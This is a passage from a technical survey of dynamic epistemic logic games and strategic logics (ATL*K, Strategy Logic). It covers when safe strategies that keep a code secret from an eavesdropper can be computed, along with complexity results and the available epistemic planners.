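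Maubert and Murano support the uninformed semantics by noting that each component of a distributed system often receives only its own strategy. An agent may not have full access even to her own strategy. If she receives her instructions one step at a time, she doesn't know what they would have been in a different play, so she can't rule out a history for departing from her strategy.

Following an observation by Puchala (2010), Maubert and Murano show that an agent with perfect recall who remembers her own actions never considers it possible that she has acted against her own strategy, as long as she keeps the same strategy and the same powers of observation. Suppose she can't tell h from h′, and h follows her uniform strategy. At each of her turns, the two histories looked the same to her, so the strategy prescribed the same action in both. She remembers taking that action, so h′ follows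 the strategy too. The sender c remembers her own actions because she can tell all her own events apart.

For a secrecy constraint, the uninformed semantics is riskier. An informed agent considers fewer histories possible, so she knows at least as much about the facts as an uninformed one. A plan that is safe under the uninformed semantics can therefore still leak the secret to an informed agent. Cryptographers usually design for an attacker who knows the method and lacks only the key. For the goal, the informed semantics is riskier, because under it a may count as knowing something that he would know only if somebody told him the strategy. A cautious modeller would treat e as informed and a as uninformed.

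Some newer logics allow such combinations. In *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies*, Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021) write that most existing work assumes either that agents know none of each other's strategies or that they know all of them, and that some papers mix the two inconsistently. Their semantics specifies whose strategies each agent knows. In *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden (2014) instead include the strategies that the agents are using in each state of the system. Their logic can then express what an agent would know if she became aware of some of these strategies. One of their applications is computer security policies.

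It may also matter whether c knows that e knows her strategy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) describes this with sets of sequences of agents. The sequence ec means that e knows c's strategy, and cec means that c knows that e knows it. If the set contains ec but not cec, e can infer the code from an "always true" reset, and c is unaware of the danger. If it also contains cec, c has a reason to choose a different rule.

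Their main example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game with imperfect information. A player who knows his partner's strategy can learn from her moves. In the position they analyse, she can safely make a particular move only if she knows that he knows her strategy. They also show that agents need common knowledge of strategies to solve the binary consensus problem, a standard task in distributed computing.

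Because of this flexibility, an agent in their semantics can fail to know something without knowing that she fails to know it. For example, an agent who has not learned another's strategy may consider it possible that she has. The equivalence relations of the two-bit example rule this out. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that when all strategies are common knowledge, agents again know what they do not know.

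### Which of these games an algorithm can solve

Maubert and colleagues (2020) study whether a distributed strategy exists for objectives in LTLK under the uninformed semantics. LTLK can express both forms of safety, so their results apply directly to both.

| Actions | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional actions | two cooperating players; the objective is just to reach a goal | undecidable |
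| Propositional actions | hierarchical information; any LTLK objective | decidable |
| Public actions | any LTLK objective; any set of initial worlds | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Public announcements | no X and no temporal operator inside a knowledge operator; turns in a fixed rotation; one initial world | PSPACE-complete |

The class 2EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time.

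**Two cooperating players.** With propositional actions, an algorithm can find strategies for an omniscient controller, but no algorithm can do so for two agents who each see something different. The proof, in the 2019 paper, uses a team game from Coulombe and Lynch's (2018) work on cooperative video games. Two teammates play against one opponent on a finite automaton. In each round, the opponent feeds two bits into the automaton. One teammate sees only the first bit, the other sees only the second, and each replies with a bit of her own. The team wins if the automaton reaches a winning state before a losing one.

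The classical version of this result goes back to Peterson and Reif in 1979. The usual proof has the teammates separately recite the steps of a computation. Neither knows which step the other is reciting, and the automaton can check whether their answers are consistent. They can be sure of passing every check only if they recite the true computation, so deciding whether they can win would mean deciding the halting problem.

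Maubert and colleagues translate the game into DEL using an initial model with a single world and a goal formula that is only about facts. The undecidability therefore comes from having to coordinate two strategies that rely on different information, not from nested knowledge in the goal.

**Hierarchical information.** The problem becomes decidable if the team members can be ordered so that each observes at least as much as the next. This means that if a member can't tell two worlds or two events apart, no one later in the order can either. A better-informed member can then work out what the less-informed members will do under their strategies.

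The team of c and a has hierarchical information in both versions of the example, with c first. The team of c and b does not, because c knows the bits and b knows whether e holds the pad. It doesn't matter that e knows something c doesn't, because the condition doesn't apply to opponents.

As in the controller's case, a finite graph can represent a game with propositional actions. Puchala announced in 2010 that games on such graphs are decidable with hierarchical information, and Maubert and Murano proved a more general result that also covers branching-time objectives. Each team member with a different view of the game adds an exponential to the running time.

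The order is easy to break. If the agents remember their own actions, the better-informed ones must also see every action the less-informed ones take. If a could act without c noticing, the team of c and a would no longer qualify.

This result also depends on the uninformed semantics. Van der Meyden and Wilke showed in 2005 that, for games given as explicit graphs, the informed version is undecidable even with hierarchical information. Maubert and colleagues think their own result would probably fail under the informed semantics too. A modeller who worries about an informed eavesdropper can still compute a strategy under the uninformed semantics and test it afterwards. If it fails, she has to look for another, and there may be no general algorithm for deciding whether one exists.

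When actions are **public**, meaning that everyone sees every move, the team members may have any information. The team of c and b is an example. The proof turns the infinite tree of histories into a finite game.

After a sequence of public events, an agent can confuse the current history only with histories that contain the same events and start from a different world. Each initial world therefore appears at most once in the part of the model that is connected to the current history. So the bound from planning with public actions applies, and m initial worlds and n facts give at most (2ⁿ + 1)^m models. A position also specifies which of the m worlds is the actual one, so the number of positions is at most

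m(2ⁿ + 1)^m.

If we leave out whose turn it is, the bound is 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 for the four-world example and 8 × 9⁸ = 344,373,768 for the eight-world variant. Adding one fact whose truth value only e knows multiplies the bound by more than 100,000.

The number of positions reached can be far smaller. If c uses only her four public actions and the initial worlds are 110 and 111, the players can reach just five models: the initial one, one after each of the three statements, and the one in which everything is public. With two possible actual worlds, this makes ten positions.

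Maubert and colleagues solve the finite game by applying a known model-checking theorem for ATL\*K, a logic of strategies, time and knowledge. Model checking takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula and exponential in the size of the game. The game can be exponentially larger than its description in DEL, so the total time is doubly exponential. This is unavoidable in the worst case, as it is for controllers.

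If c is the only member of her team and wants to know that she is safe until the goal, a simpler method takes only exponential time. We treat all the worlds she considers possible as a single position and apply every action to all of them. The position also records, for each world, whether the goal has been reached there. She loses if a bad state occurs in any world where the goal hasn't yet been reached, and wins once it has been reached in all the worlds that remain. Because every move is public, c always knows which position she is in, so we can drop the uniformity requirement. The number of positions is exponential in the number of worlds and facts, and the backward computation for safety until the goal solves the game.

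DEL games are turn-based because the product update executes one action at a time. *Reasoning about Reachability and Concurrency in DEL Games* (Stranieri, 2022) summarises an extension in which the agents move simultaneously. If two agents try to give the same fact different values, a scheduler decides which actions take effect. The existence of a distributed strategy remains decidable if both the actions and the scheduler's decisions are public.

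### A correction to the treatment of uniformity

The 2019 paper already gave algorithms for public announcements and public actions when the objective is to reach a goal. They add one step to the alternating algorithm for controllers. After a team member chooses an action, the algorithm makes a universal choice among all the worlds she can't tell from the current one, and continues from there. The action must then work in every world she considers possible, which was meant to force the strategy to be uniform.

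In 2020, Maubert and colleagues wrote that this step doesn't enforce uniformity correctly. The eight-world variant shows one way it goes wrong. Suppose c has only her public actions, the single initial world is 110, and the goal is that a knows the code and e doesn't. The masked announcement achieves this. But after c chooses it, the extra step can move the game to 111, where e learns the code. No other public action helps in 111 either, so the algorithm reports that c has no winning strategy. In effect, it requires c to know that her strategy wins, although the strategy only has to win from 110.

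With public actions and one initial world, the correction is to remove the extra step, because any strategy that wins from that world can be made uniform. If two histories that an agent can't tell apart both start in the initial world, they contain the same public events and are therefore identical. If one starts elsewhere, the strategy doesn't have to win there, so we can change its action there to match. The 2019 paper's complexity results therefore remain correct and match those for controllers.

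This argument fails when there are several initial worlds. If c has to win from both 110 and 111, changing her action in one world to match the other could make her lose in the world where she changed it. Maubert and colleagues say that the older approach was not sound in this setting, and use the finite game instead.

### Shortening plays for public announcements

For public announcements, the 2020 paper's method avoids building the whole game. As in planning, a play contains fewer informative announcements than there are worlds. The players may make any number of uninformative announcements in between, but the proof shows that a winning team never needs long runs of them.

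Maubert and colleagues construct an *eager* strategy from a winning strategy σ. On her turn, an agent works out what σ would prescribe for her if everyone kept making uninformative announcements. If σ would eventually prescribe an informative one, she makes it now. For example, if σ prescribes that c do nothing for ten rounds and then make the masked announcement, under the eager strategy she makes it on her first turn.

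Apart from repetitions, every play of the eager strategy passes through the same sequence of models as some play of σ in which the opponents also wait during the rounds that the eager strategy skips. Agents take turns in a fixed order, so any agent with something informative to say can say it within one round. The algorithm therefore only has to examine plays of length at most the number of agents times the number of worlds, and can assume that the last model then repeats forever. With two agents and four worlds, the limit is eight moves.

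The conditions on the formula ensure that skipping repetitions doesn't change its truth value. A formula with X can express that a learns the code at exactly the tenth step, which becomes false if c speaks earlier. Temporal operators inside a knowledge operator would make an agent's knowledge depend on other possible futures as well as on the current model. Without them, the algorithm can evaluate every knowledge formula in the current model and treat the result as an ordinary fact.

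The algorithm then searches the tree of plays depth first, as in the controller's case, and checks the formula on each branch in polynomial time, so it needs only polynomial memory. With a single initial world, though, the method can find only strategies that are in fact safe. For c to know that her announcements are safe, the problem needs several initial worlds, and the exact complexity of that case was still open when the paper appeared.

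## Checking safe abilities with strategic logics

For each game so far, we have asked only whether some strategy guarantees the objective. Strategic logics express the claim that one does as a formula, "c can guarantee ψ", which we can negate, put after a knowledge operator or make part of a larger objective.

### Formulas about what a coalition can do

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in 1997. Its main operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, means "the agents in coalition C have a strategy to ensure that". In ATL, exactly one temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, as in ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬bad, which means "c can stay safe for ever". ATL\* allows any combination of temporal operators after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, so it also contains ⟨⟨c⟩⟩(G ¬bad ∧ F goal).

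Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002), in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, extended ATL with knowledge operators and called the result ATEL. One of their formulas expresses that two agents can share a piece of information without revealing it to a third. For the two-bit example, we could write

⟨⟨c, a⟩⟩F (Kw_a p ∧ ¬Kw_e p).

This version requires safety only when the goal is reached, so c can satisfy it by reading p aloud and then resetting it. The formula ⟨⟨c, a⟩⟩(¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬bad)) excludes that plan.

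ATL\*K adds knowledge to ATL\*. Maubert, Pinchinat and colleagues (2020), in *Concurrent Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, define it with two kinds of formula, φ for histories and ψ for plays:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | K_i φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ

ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

The truth condition for the strategy operator is:

h ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ if and only if there is a distributed strategy σ for C such that ψ is true in every play that follows σ from h, or from any history that some member of C cannot tell from h.

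Agents outside C may do anything. With the empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that ψ is true whatever anyone does.

This is the subjective reading, in which every member of C knows that the strategy works. The objective reading considers only plays that continue h itself. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017) point out in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* that the subjective operator can already express knowledge. The formula φ U φ is true exactly when φ is true now, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(φ U φ) means the same as K_a φ.

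In both readings the strategies are uniform. ATEL originally had no such requirement, and Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates the problem with a guard who sets a vault's one-digit code to 0 or 1 and a robber who doesn't know the code and gets one try before an alarm goes off. In ATEL the robber "can" open the vault, because "enter 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1" counts as a strategy. It is even true in ATEL that he knows he can. In a safety analysis, allowing such strategies would credit e with attacks she can't carry out, and c with plans that depend on whether e holds the pad, which c never finds out.

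Requiring strategies to be uniform lets us distinguish knowing that a safe strategy exists from knowing which strategy is safe. In the eight-world variant with public actions only, c's goal ψ was to tell a the code if e lacks the pad, and never to let e learn it. Announcing the masked bit achieves ψ in world 110, and doing nothing achieves it in world 111. K_c⟨⟨c⟩⟩ψ is true on the objective reading, since c has a winning strategy in each world she considers possible, but ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ψ is false on the subjective reading, since no single strategy wins in both worlds. A designer who wants c to act on her own needs the subjective formula to hold.

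### Why one strategy must meet both demands

At the start of the ten-position game with public actions,

⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬bad ∧ ⟨⟨c⟩⟩(¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬bad))

is true, but ⟨⟨c⟩⟩(G ¬bad ∧ F goal) is false. For the first ability c does nothing, and for the second she makes the masked announcement. If a designer checks the two requirements separately, both checks succeed and there is still no strategy that meets both.

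With full information, ATL can express the joint demand by nesting one ability inside another:

⟨⟨c⟩⟩(¬bad U (goal ∧ ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬bad)).

The nested formula means that c can safely reach a goal state from which she can stay safe for ever. If it is true, she can follow one strategy to reach such a state and then switch to another that keeps her safe. Conversely, any single strategy that reaches the goal and always stays safe passes through such a state. In the ten-position game, the only safe goal positions are those after the masked announcement. The environment can then publish the pad, so the inner formula is false at those positions and the nested formula is false too. If c can also reset the code, both formulas become true.

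Jamroga uses the same technique for two robots that must move a carriage to three places in any order, and notes that the nested version can be exponentially longer. The technique also depends on memory. In another of his examples, a robot must clean and make a delivery, and both tasks start from the same state. If the robot's strategy can depend only on the current state, it repeats one task forever. The nested ATL formula is still true, because each ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ introduces a new strategy.

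That freedom to choose again can make a formula weaker than it looks. If the environment never acts, c can satisfy ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G⟨⟨c⟩⟩F goal by doing nothing for ever, because at every moment she could still make the masked announcement. Jamroga describes a variant of ATL\* with irrevocable strategies, in which the outer choice also binds c inside the nested formula, so doing nothing for ever no longer satisfies it.

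Under partial information, nesting can fail even for an agent with perfect recall. Suppose the code authorises a transfer, and agent c doesn't know whether agent a has already made it. She can wait, or order a transfer and then look at the account. The goal is for a to have made the transfer, and the bad state is one where he has made it twice.

| Situation at the start | If c waits for ever | If c orders a transfer, then waits |
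|---|---|---|
| a has made the transfer | safe, goal reached | goal already reached, then bad |
| a has not made it | safe, goal never reached | safe, goal reached |

The nested formula is true on the subjective reading. Its outer strategy is to order a transfer at once. In the first row the goal already holds before c acts, and she could stay safe by waiting. In the second row she reaches the goal after one step, sees this in the account, and can then wait. But no single strategy meets both demands in both rows, because c can't recognise when she should switch.

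We can repair the formula by requiring her to recognise it:

⟨⟨c⟩⟩(¬bad U (K_c goal ∧ ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬bad)).

If this is true, c has one strategy for both demands. The reverse doesn't hold, because a strategy can reach the goal safely without c ever finding out that it has. The ATL\* formula with a single ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ is therefore the reliable way to state the joint demand.

Other pairs of demands raise the same issue. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, asks whether a coalition has one strategy that both enforces a temporal objective and keeps a long-run average above a threshold. For example, c might have to keep e ignorant forever while a knows the current code at 90% of steps in the long run. With a threshold on one quantity, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL\* without averages. Finite-memory strategies can reach every threshold strictly below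 the best that unlimited memory can guarantee.

### Properties that LTLK cannot state

An LTLK formula describes what happens in a play and what agents know during it. It can't refer to what an agent could have done instead, so it can't express several natural safety requirements.

On the objective reading, K_c⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬bad means that agent c knows it can stay safe. The nearest LTLK formula, K_c G ¬bad, means that c knows no bad state will occur. This second formula is false at the start of the two-bit example, because in some plays c reads the code aloud. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) similarly uses ATL with knowledge to express whether a player knows that she can win while an opponent removes links from a graph.

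**At every moment the team can still return to a safe state.** The formula is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨c⟩⟩F ¬bad. It suits a secret that e may hold briefly but not permanently. It requires only that c always have a way back to a safe state, whereas the LTLK formula GF ¬bad requires the play to keep returning to one. CTL\*K can express that some continuation leads back, but that continuation may depend on what the environment does.

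**An opponent cannot force a bad state.** Writing *env* for the environment, this is ¬⟨⟨env⟩⟩F bad. It is most useful inside an objective, as in

⟨⟨c⟩⟩(¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬⟨⟨env⟩⟩F bad)),

which requires c to deliver the code and reach a point after which the environment can't force a leak.

The table evaluates these formulas at the start of the game, with c to move.

| Formula | Public actions only | With reset |
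|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬bad | true | true |
| ¬⟨⟨env⟩⟩F bad | true | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨c⟩⟩F ¬bad | false | true |
| ⟨⟨c⟩⟩(G ¬bad ∧ F goal) | false | true |

In the third row, no public action on c's list makes e forget the code once c has read it aloud. With reset, c can replace the code on her next turn.

The first two rows agree because, in a turn-based game with full information, either c has a strategy that keeps the play safe or the environment has one that forces a bad state. With partial information, both can lack such a strategy. Suppose e gets one try at a door that opens with the current code. On the subjective reading, she can't force it open, because whichever bit she enters is wrong in some world she considers possible. But c and a can't guarantee that it stays closed, because she may guess right. Requiring only that the opponent can't force a bad state is therefore too weak,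 and the designer needs ⟨⟨c, a⟩⟩G ¬bad.

### Using a model checker as a planner

Model checking decides whether a formula is true in a given model, which is called *verification*. *Synthesis* also has to produce the strategy.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge took the idea of treating planning as model checking from Giunchiglia and Traverso, who had applied it to classical planning. The domain becomes a model, the goal becomes the formula "some path reaches the goal", and a path that makes the formula true is a plan. For several agents, the formula becomes ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F goal, and a strategy that makes it true is a joint plan.

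Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's algorithm computes the set of states in which each subformula is true, starting with the innermost. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U χ), it works backwards, as in the games against the environment, and at each step finds the states from which C can force the next state into the current set. For K_a φ, it keeps the states where φ is true in every state that agent a considers possible.

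This takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but the game graph of a DEL problem can be exponentially larger than its description. The algorithm also has the same flaw as ATEL, in that it doesn't check that strategies are uniform.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge tested the approach with MOCHA, a model checker for ATL. MOCHA has no knowledge operators, so they replaced "a knows φ" with "φ is true in every reachable state where a's own memory is the same as it is now". Their system had two trains, a tunnel with room for one, and a controller for the lights. Only a train inside the tunnel knows that the other train is not in it. The two trains and the controller could therefore bring about this knowledge together, but no smaller group could.

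MOCHA reports that a strategy exists but doesn't output the strategy. If the algorithm keeps its intermediate sets, we can read the strategy from them as before.

A planner can also recover a strategy from yes-or-no answers by asking, for each available move, whether the formula is still true afterwards. With full information this is enough for safety. For a goal it isn't, because doing nothing may preserve the ability for ever. The remedy is to count steps:

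φ₀ = goal ∧ ¬bad, and φ_{k+1} = φ₀ ∨ (¬bad ∧ ⟨⟨c⟩⟩X φ_k).

If φ_k is true and φ₀ is not, c chooses a move that makes φ_{k−1} true whatever the environment does. Under partial information, this procedure can fail in the same way as the nested formula, because the answers after different histories may rely on different strategies.

MOCHA handles ATL but not ATL\*, so it can check the joint demand only in its nested form. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents a newer automata-based tool for ATL\* with perfect-recall strategies.

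If the designer has already fixed everyone's strategy, checking whether an observer can learn the secret requires no strategy operator. Bollig (2026) studies such questions for observers with perfect recall in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*. The formulas can refer to the past, so they can require that e never learn what the code was at the start, even after a reset. Nested knowledge operators must all belong to the same agent, which excludes "a knows that e does not know". Checking these formulas is EXPSPACE-complete, so it needs exponential memory in the worst case, even with one agent and one knowledge operator.

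### Public actions

No algorithm can check ATL formulas in general when agents have partial information and perfect recall. Belardinelli and colleagues note that this is already true with three agents and the single formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G p, "agents 1 and 2 can keep p true forever". The problem is therefore undecidable even for a pure safety question, with no goal or knowledge operator.

They prove that the problem becomes decidable if all actions are public. Their models are finite game graphs in which all agents move at once. Such a graph has only public actions if, whenever an agent can't tell two states apart and the agents act differently in them, that agent can tell the resulting states apart. Poker and bridge fit this description, since players don't know each other's cards but see every move.

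As in DEL games with public actions, an agent can then confuse two histories only if their actions are identical, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state. This allows Belardinelli and colleagues to build, for each subformula and each initial state, a finite automaton that reads action sequences and accepts those after which the subformula is true:

1. For a fact, the automaton follows the game and checks the current state.
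2. For K_a φ, it runs the automata for φ from all initial states in parallel. It also records which initial states a still can't rule out, and accepts if φ is true for each of them.
3. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, it tracks the progress of ψ. When the input ends, it must decide whether C has a winning strategy from that point.

The last decision uses automata that read infinite trees. Each tree lists the action that a strategy prescribes after every sequence of joint actions, separately for each initial state. One automaton checks that the strategy is uniform, and another checks that every play that follows it satisfies ψ. If some tree passes both tests, C has the ability, and it always has a strategy with finite memory that passes too.

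The procedure takes doubly exponential time, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. ATL\* with full information has the same complexity, so partial information doesn't raise the complexity class when actions are public. The theorem covers the objective and subjective readings, as well as common and distributed knowledge.

One of the paper's examples, the muddy children puzzle, is harder to accept. Each child sees the other children's foreheads but not her own, and the father can announce either that at least one child is muddy or that none is. Belardinelli and colleagues claim that he alone can get every child to know whether she is muddy, even if his statements needn't be true. He could use his i-th statement as a coded message about the i-th child.

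By their definition, however, an agent considers every history that fits her observations, including those in which the father doesn't use the code. The actions in the example have no preconditions, so the father could say the same words whether or not the child is muddy, and she learns nothing from them. The formula is true only under the informed semantics, in which the children know his strategy. This doesn't affect the theorem.

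Sierra Miranda and Studer avoid this ambiguity with a logic in which the modeller specifies who knows whose strategy. They prove that model checking for this logic is decidable when formulas contain no common-knowledge operator. Whether it is decidable with that operator is an open question.

### Simultaneous moves

In a turn-based game, c can act before the environment responds. If both move at the same time, she loses this advantage. The table shows the first round of the two-bit example with simultaneous moves.

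| c | Environment | a knows the current code | e knows the current code |
|---|---|---|---|
| masked announcement | does nothing | yes | no |
| masked announcement | publishes q | yes | yes |
| reset | does nothing | yes | no |
| reset | publishes q | yes | no |

When agents took turns and all actions were public, c could at least stay safe until the goal was reached by making the masked announcement first. Now the environment may publish the pad in the same round as the announcement, so a and e learn the code at the same time. Reset still works, because the old pad reveals nothing about the new code.

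Maubert and colleagues replace the ordinary product update with a concurrent product, which executes a *joint action* consisting of one action per agent. Their example has two robots and a container that is on the left or the right. Robot i can push the container to the right, robot j can push it to the left, and either robot can instead wait to restore its energy. A push requires energy, and uses it up unless the container is already on the side the robot is pushing towards. Two observers can't tell pushing from waiting, and one of them also doesn't know where the container is.

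If both robots push, their actions *conflict*, because one would make the fact "left" true and the other would make it false. A *scheduler* then cancels as few actions as necessary to remove the conflict. An agent whose action is cancelled instead performs a *ghost action*, which affects no shared fact but may affect facts that only this agent can change, such as its energy. Here, the ghost of pushing is waiting, so the scheduler chooses between "i pushes, j waits" and "i waits, j pushes".

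The concurrent product then works as follows:

1. The new worlds are the pairs of an old world and a joint action that remains after the scheduler has resolved any conflict.
2. An agent can't tell two such pairs apart when he can't tell the old worlds apart and can't tell apart what any agent did.
3. Each fact takes the value on which all the actions that affect it agree.

The robots' model starts with two worlds, one for each position of the container. Three joint actions are free of conflict (i pushes, j pushes, or both wait), so the product has six worlds.

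A strategy must succeed whatever the scheduler decides, so the scheduler is in effect another opponent. Suppose the container is on the right and j wants it on the left. If i pushes in every round and the scheduler always favours i, then j never succeeds. Maubert and colleagues suggest adding a fairness condition, under which an agent who is in conflict infinitely often wins infinitely often. Then j succeeds by always pushing. Fairness doesn't help an agent who must prevent a bad state, however, since a single unfavourable decision can cause one.

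Maubert and colleagues prove two results about checking ATL\*K on these games.

**Public actions.** The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete if all actions are public, everyone can see which actions the scheduler cancelled, and no two actions have the same ghost. If two actions shared a ghost, agents might be unable to tell which one somebody had attempted. The proof first builds a finite game, at most exponentially larger than the DEL description. It then makes the scheduler an extra player with full information and splits each round into the agents' choice followed by the scheduler's decision. This makes the transitions deterministic, so the theorem of Belardinelli and colleagues applies.

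With propositional actions, the problem is decidable if the agents have hierarchical information, but its complexity is non-elementary: no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time for all inputs. For a given input, the number of exponentials is the larger of the number of agents with different powers of observation and the number of alternations between different agents' knowledge operators in the formula.

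The second result covers the robots. Their actions aren't public, and the ghost of pushing is an ordinary action, so nobody can tell a cancelled push from a voluntary wait. But all the actions are propositional, and we can order the agents by how much they see, from the robots, who see everything, to the observer who sees least.

The hierarchy must now include every agent, because a formula can refer to the abilities of any coalition. When we only looked for a strategy for c and a, it didn't matter what e could observe. The four-world example still qualifies, with the order c, a, e, but the eight-world variant doesn't, because c knows the bits and e knows whether she holds the pad.

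### Naming strategies

ATL\* can't refer to the same strategy twice. Suppose again that c wants a to know the code and e to know the pad, but only the environment can publish the pad. c can reset the code and wait, which is safe against every environment and reaches the goal if the environment cooperates. ATL\* can express that c can stay safe, and that c and the environment together can reach the goal, but c may need a different strategy for each.

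Strategy Logic gives strategies names. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ for "there is a strategy x", (c, x) for "c follows x", and A for "in every play that follows the strategies now in use". The requirement becomes

⟨⟨x⟩⟩(c, x)(A G ¬bad ∧ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩(env, y) A F goal).

The inner part gives the environment a strategy y while c continues to follow x. The logic can also assign one strategy to two agents, or express that no agent gains by changing strategy, as in a Nash equilibrium.

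Under partial information, each quantifier also carries an observation o, written ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ᵒ, which determines what the strategy can depend on. What an agent can observe can therefore change during a play. In one of the paper's examples, a controller keeps a system safe using all its sensors. If it loses one, it can switch to a strategy that maintains a weaker form of safety using the remaining sensors.

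*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) connects this kind of logic with hyperproperties, which compare several plays at once. Secrecy is a hyperproperty because e doesn't know the code in one play if another play looks the same to her but has a different code.

Naming strategies makes checking hard. Checking Strategy Logic under partial information is undecidable in general. Berthon and colleagues prove that it is decidable for *hierarchical instances*, in which each strategy quantifier observes at least as much as the ones outside it. Even then the problem is (k+1)-fold exponential, where k measures how many computationally demanding automaton constructions the formula requires. An agent who gains access to more data as she is promoted fits this condition. The controller that loses a sensor doesn't, because its second strategy observes less than its first, so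 the decidability result doesn't cover its safety requirement. The logic also has no knowledge operator, so to use it for the two-bit example, a modeller must first build the game graph and mark the positions where e knows the code.

### Strategies without memory

These problems also become decidable if agents are limited to memoryless strategies, which depend only on what an agent observes now. A finite game has finitely many of these strategies, so an algorithm can in principle try each one.

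*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method for ATL with partial information. For an innermost formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, the algorithm guesses a uniform strategy, deletes all moves that the strategy doesn't use, and checks whether ψ is true on every remaining path. It then treats the result as a fact and moves on to the formula that encloses it. The number of guesses grows linearly, and the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with repeated access to an NP solver.

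That result assumes an explicit list of states. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) consider compact descriptions, which, like action models, can represent exponentially more states. They prove that memoryless ATL and ATL\* on the objective reading are complete for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, the corresponding class with a solver for NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. An earlier result had placed the problem in NEXP. A single guess can establish that c has a safe strategy, but a formula may also require that an opponent has none, or combine several such questions. This helps explain why the higher class is the right one.

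For Strategy Logic with knowledge, He and colleagues obtain a complexity class that allows exponential time with polynomially many alternations between existential and universal choices. Under the subjective reading, ATL reaches its full complexity even when formulas concern only the next step.

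## Running the method: software, measured cost and checks on the model

Epistemic planners compute product updates but usually accept only a final goal. Model checkers for strategies accept conditions on the whole path, but the modeller has to supply a finished graph of states. So to find a safe plan or strategy with existing software, we usually have to add to the model, the search or the check on its output.

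### Planners and their input languages

For a long time, epistemic planners used their own input languages or none at all, which made them hard to compare. *E-PDDL* (2021) proposed a shared language for two of them, RP-MEP and EFP. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) introduced EPDDL, which covers all of DEL. A problem file gives the agents, the initial model and the goal, and a domain file gives the events and actions. A library of action types specifies which events each type of observer can tell apart. Each action assigns every agent an observer type, which can depend on a condition such as whether the agent is looking.

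The initial model of the four-world example takes only a few lines. The modeller states that p and q are true, and that it is common knowledge that c knows whether p and whether q, and that a knows whether q. By default, an agent is uncertain about any fact the description doesn't mention for that agent, so e starts out knowing neither bit. The eight-world variant needs two more statements of common knowledge, that e knows whether r and that e knows whether q ∧ r. She then knows the value of the pad if r is true, but not if r is false.

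EPDDL goals can contain knowledge operators, but the language has no equivalent of PDDL3's constraints on the whole path. A modeller can mark several worlds as possibly actual. If we mark both 110 and 111, a plan has to work in both, so we can plan from c's point of view.

The first International Epistemic Planning Competition, held with the ICAPS 2026 conference in Dublin, adopted EPDDL. The organisers provide a toolkit called plank, which reads EPDDL files, checks finished plans and includes a simple breadth-first planner. Competing planners return a list of actions, or "null" if they find no solution. This format cannot express a strategy that reacts to an environment. *Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (Burigana, 2026) scheduled the contest for May and June and the results for the conference.

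Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, built a current planner called deep as a new version of EFP. It searches through full epistemic models for a sequence of actions that makes a final goal true. MEPK, the planner in *A general multi-agent epistemic planner based on higher-order belief change*, accepts "constraints", but these are facts that are common knowledge and never change, so they can't express that e must not learn the code.

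RP-MEP translates epistemic problems into classical planning by turning statements about knowledge into ordinary facts. A classical planner that supports avoid conditions could then enforce the safety constraint directly. However, the translation excludes disjunctive beliefs, and the masked announcement gives e such a belief, namely that both bits are true or both are false. *E-PDDL* points out that RP-MEP's input language also requires the modeller to list every effect of an action by hand, including what each observer learns.

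An older planner takes the acting agents' partial information more seriously. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, start from a case in which Anne leaves her key under the doormat for Bob. Bob could take the key, but he won't know that this will work unless Anne tells him where it is. They therefore accept a plan only if each agent, when it is their turn, knows that their action is possible and that the rest of the plan will succeed. For actions α₁, …, αₙ by agents i₁, …, iₙ and a goal γ, the condition is

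K_{i₁}((α₁)) K_{i₂}((α₂)) … K_{iₙ}((αₙ)) γ,

where ((α))φ means that α can occur and that φ is certain to be true afterwards. In the eight-world variant with goal ∧ ¬bad as γ, this rules out the masked announcement, because c can't exclude 111, but it allows a reset. To require safety at every step, we can add ¬bad at the start and after each action:

¬bad ∧ K_{i₁}((α₁))(¬bad ∧ K_{i₂}((α₂))(¬bad ∧ … )).

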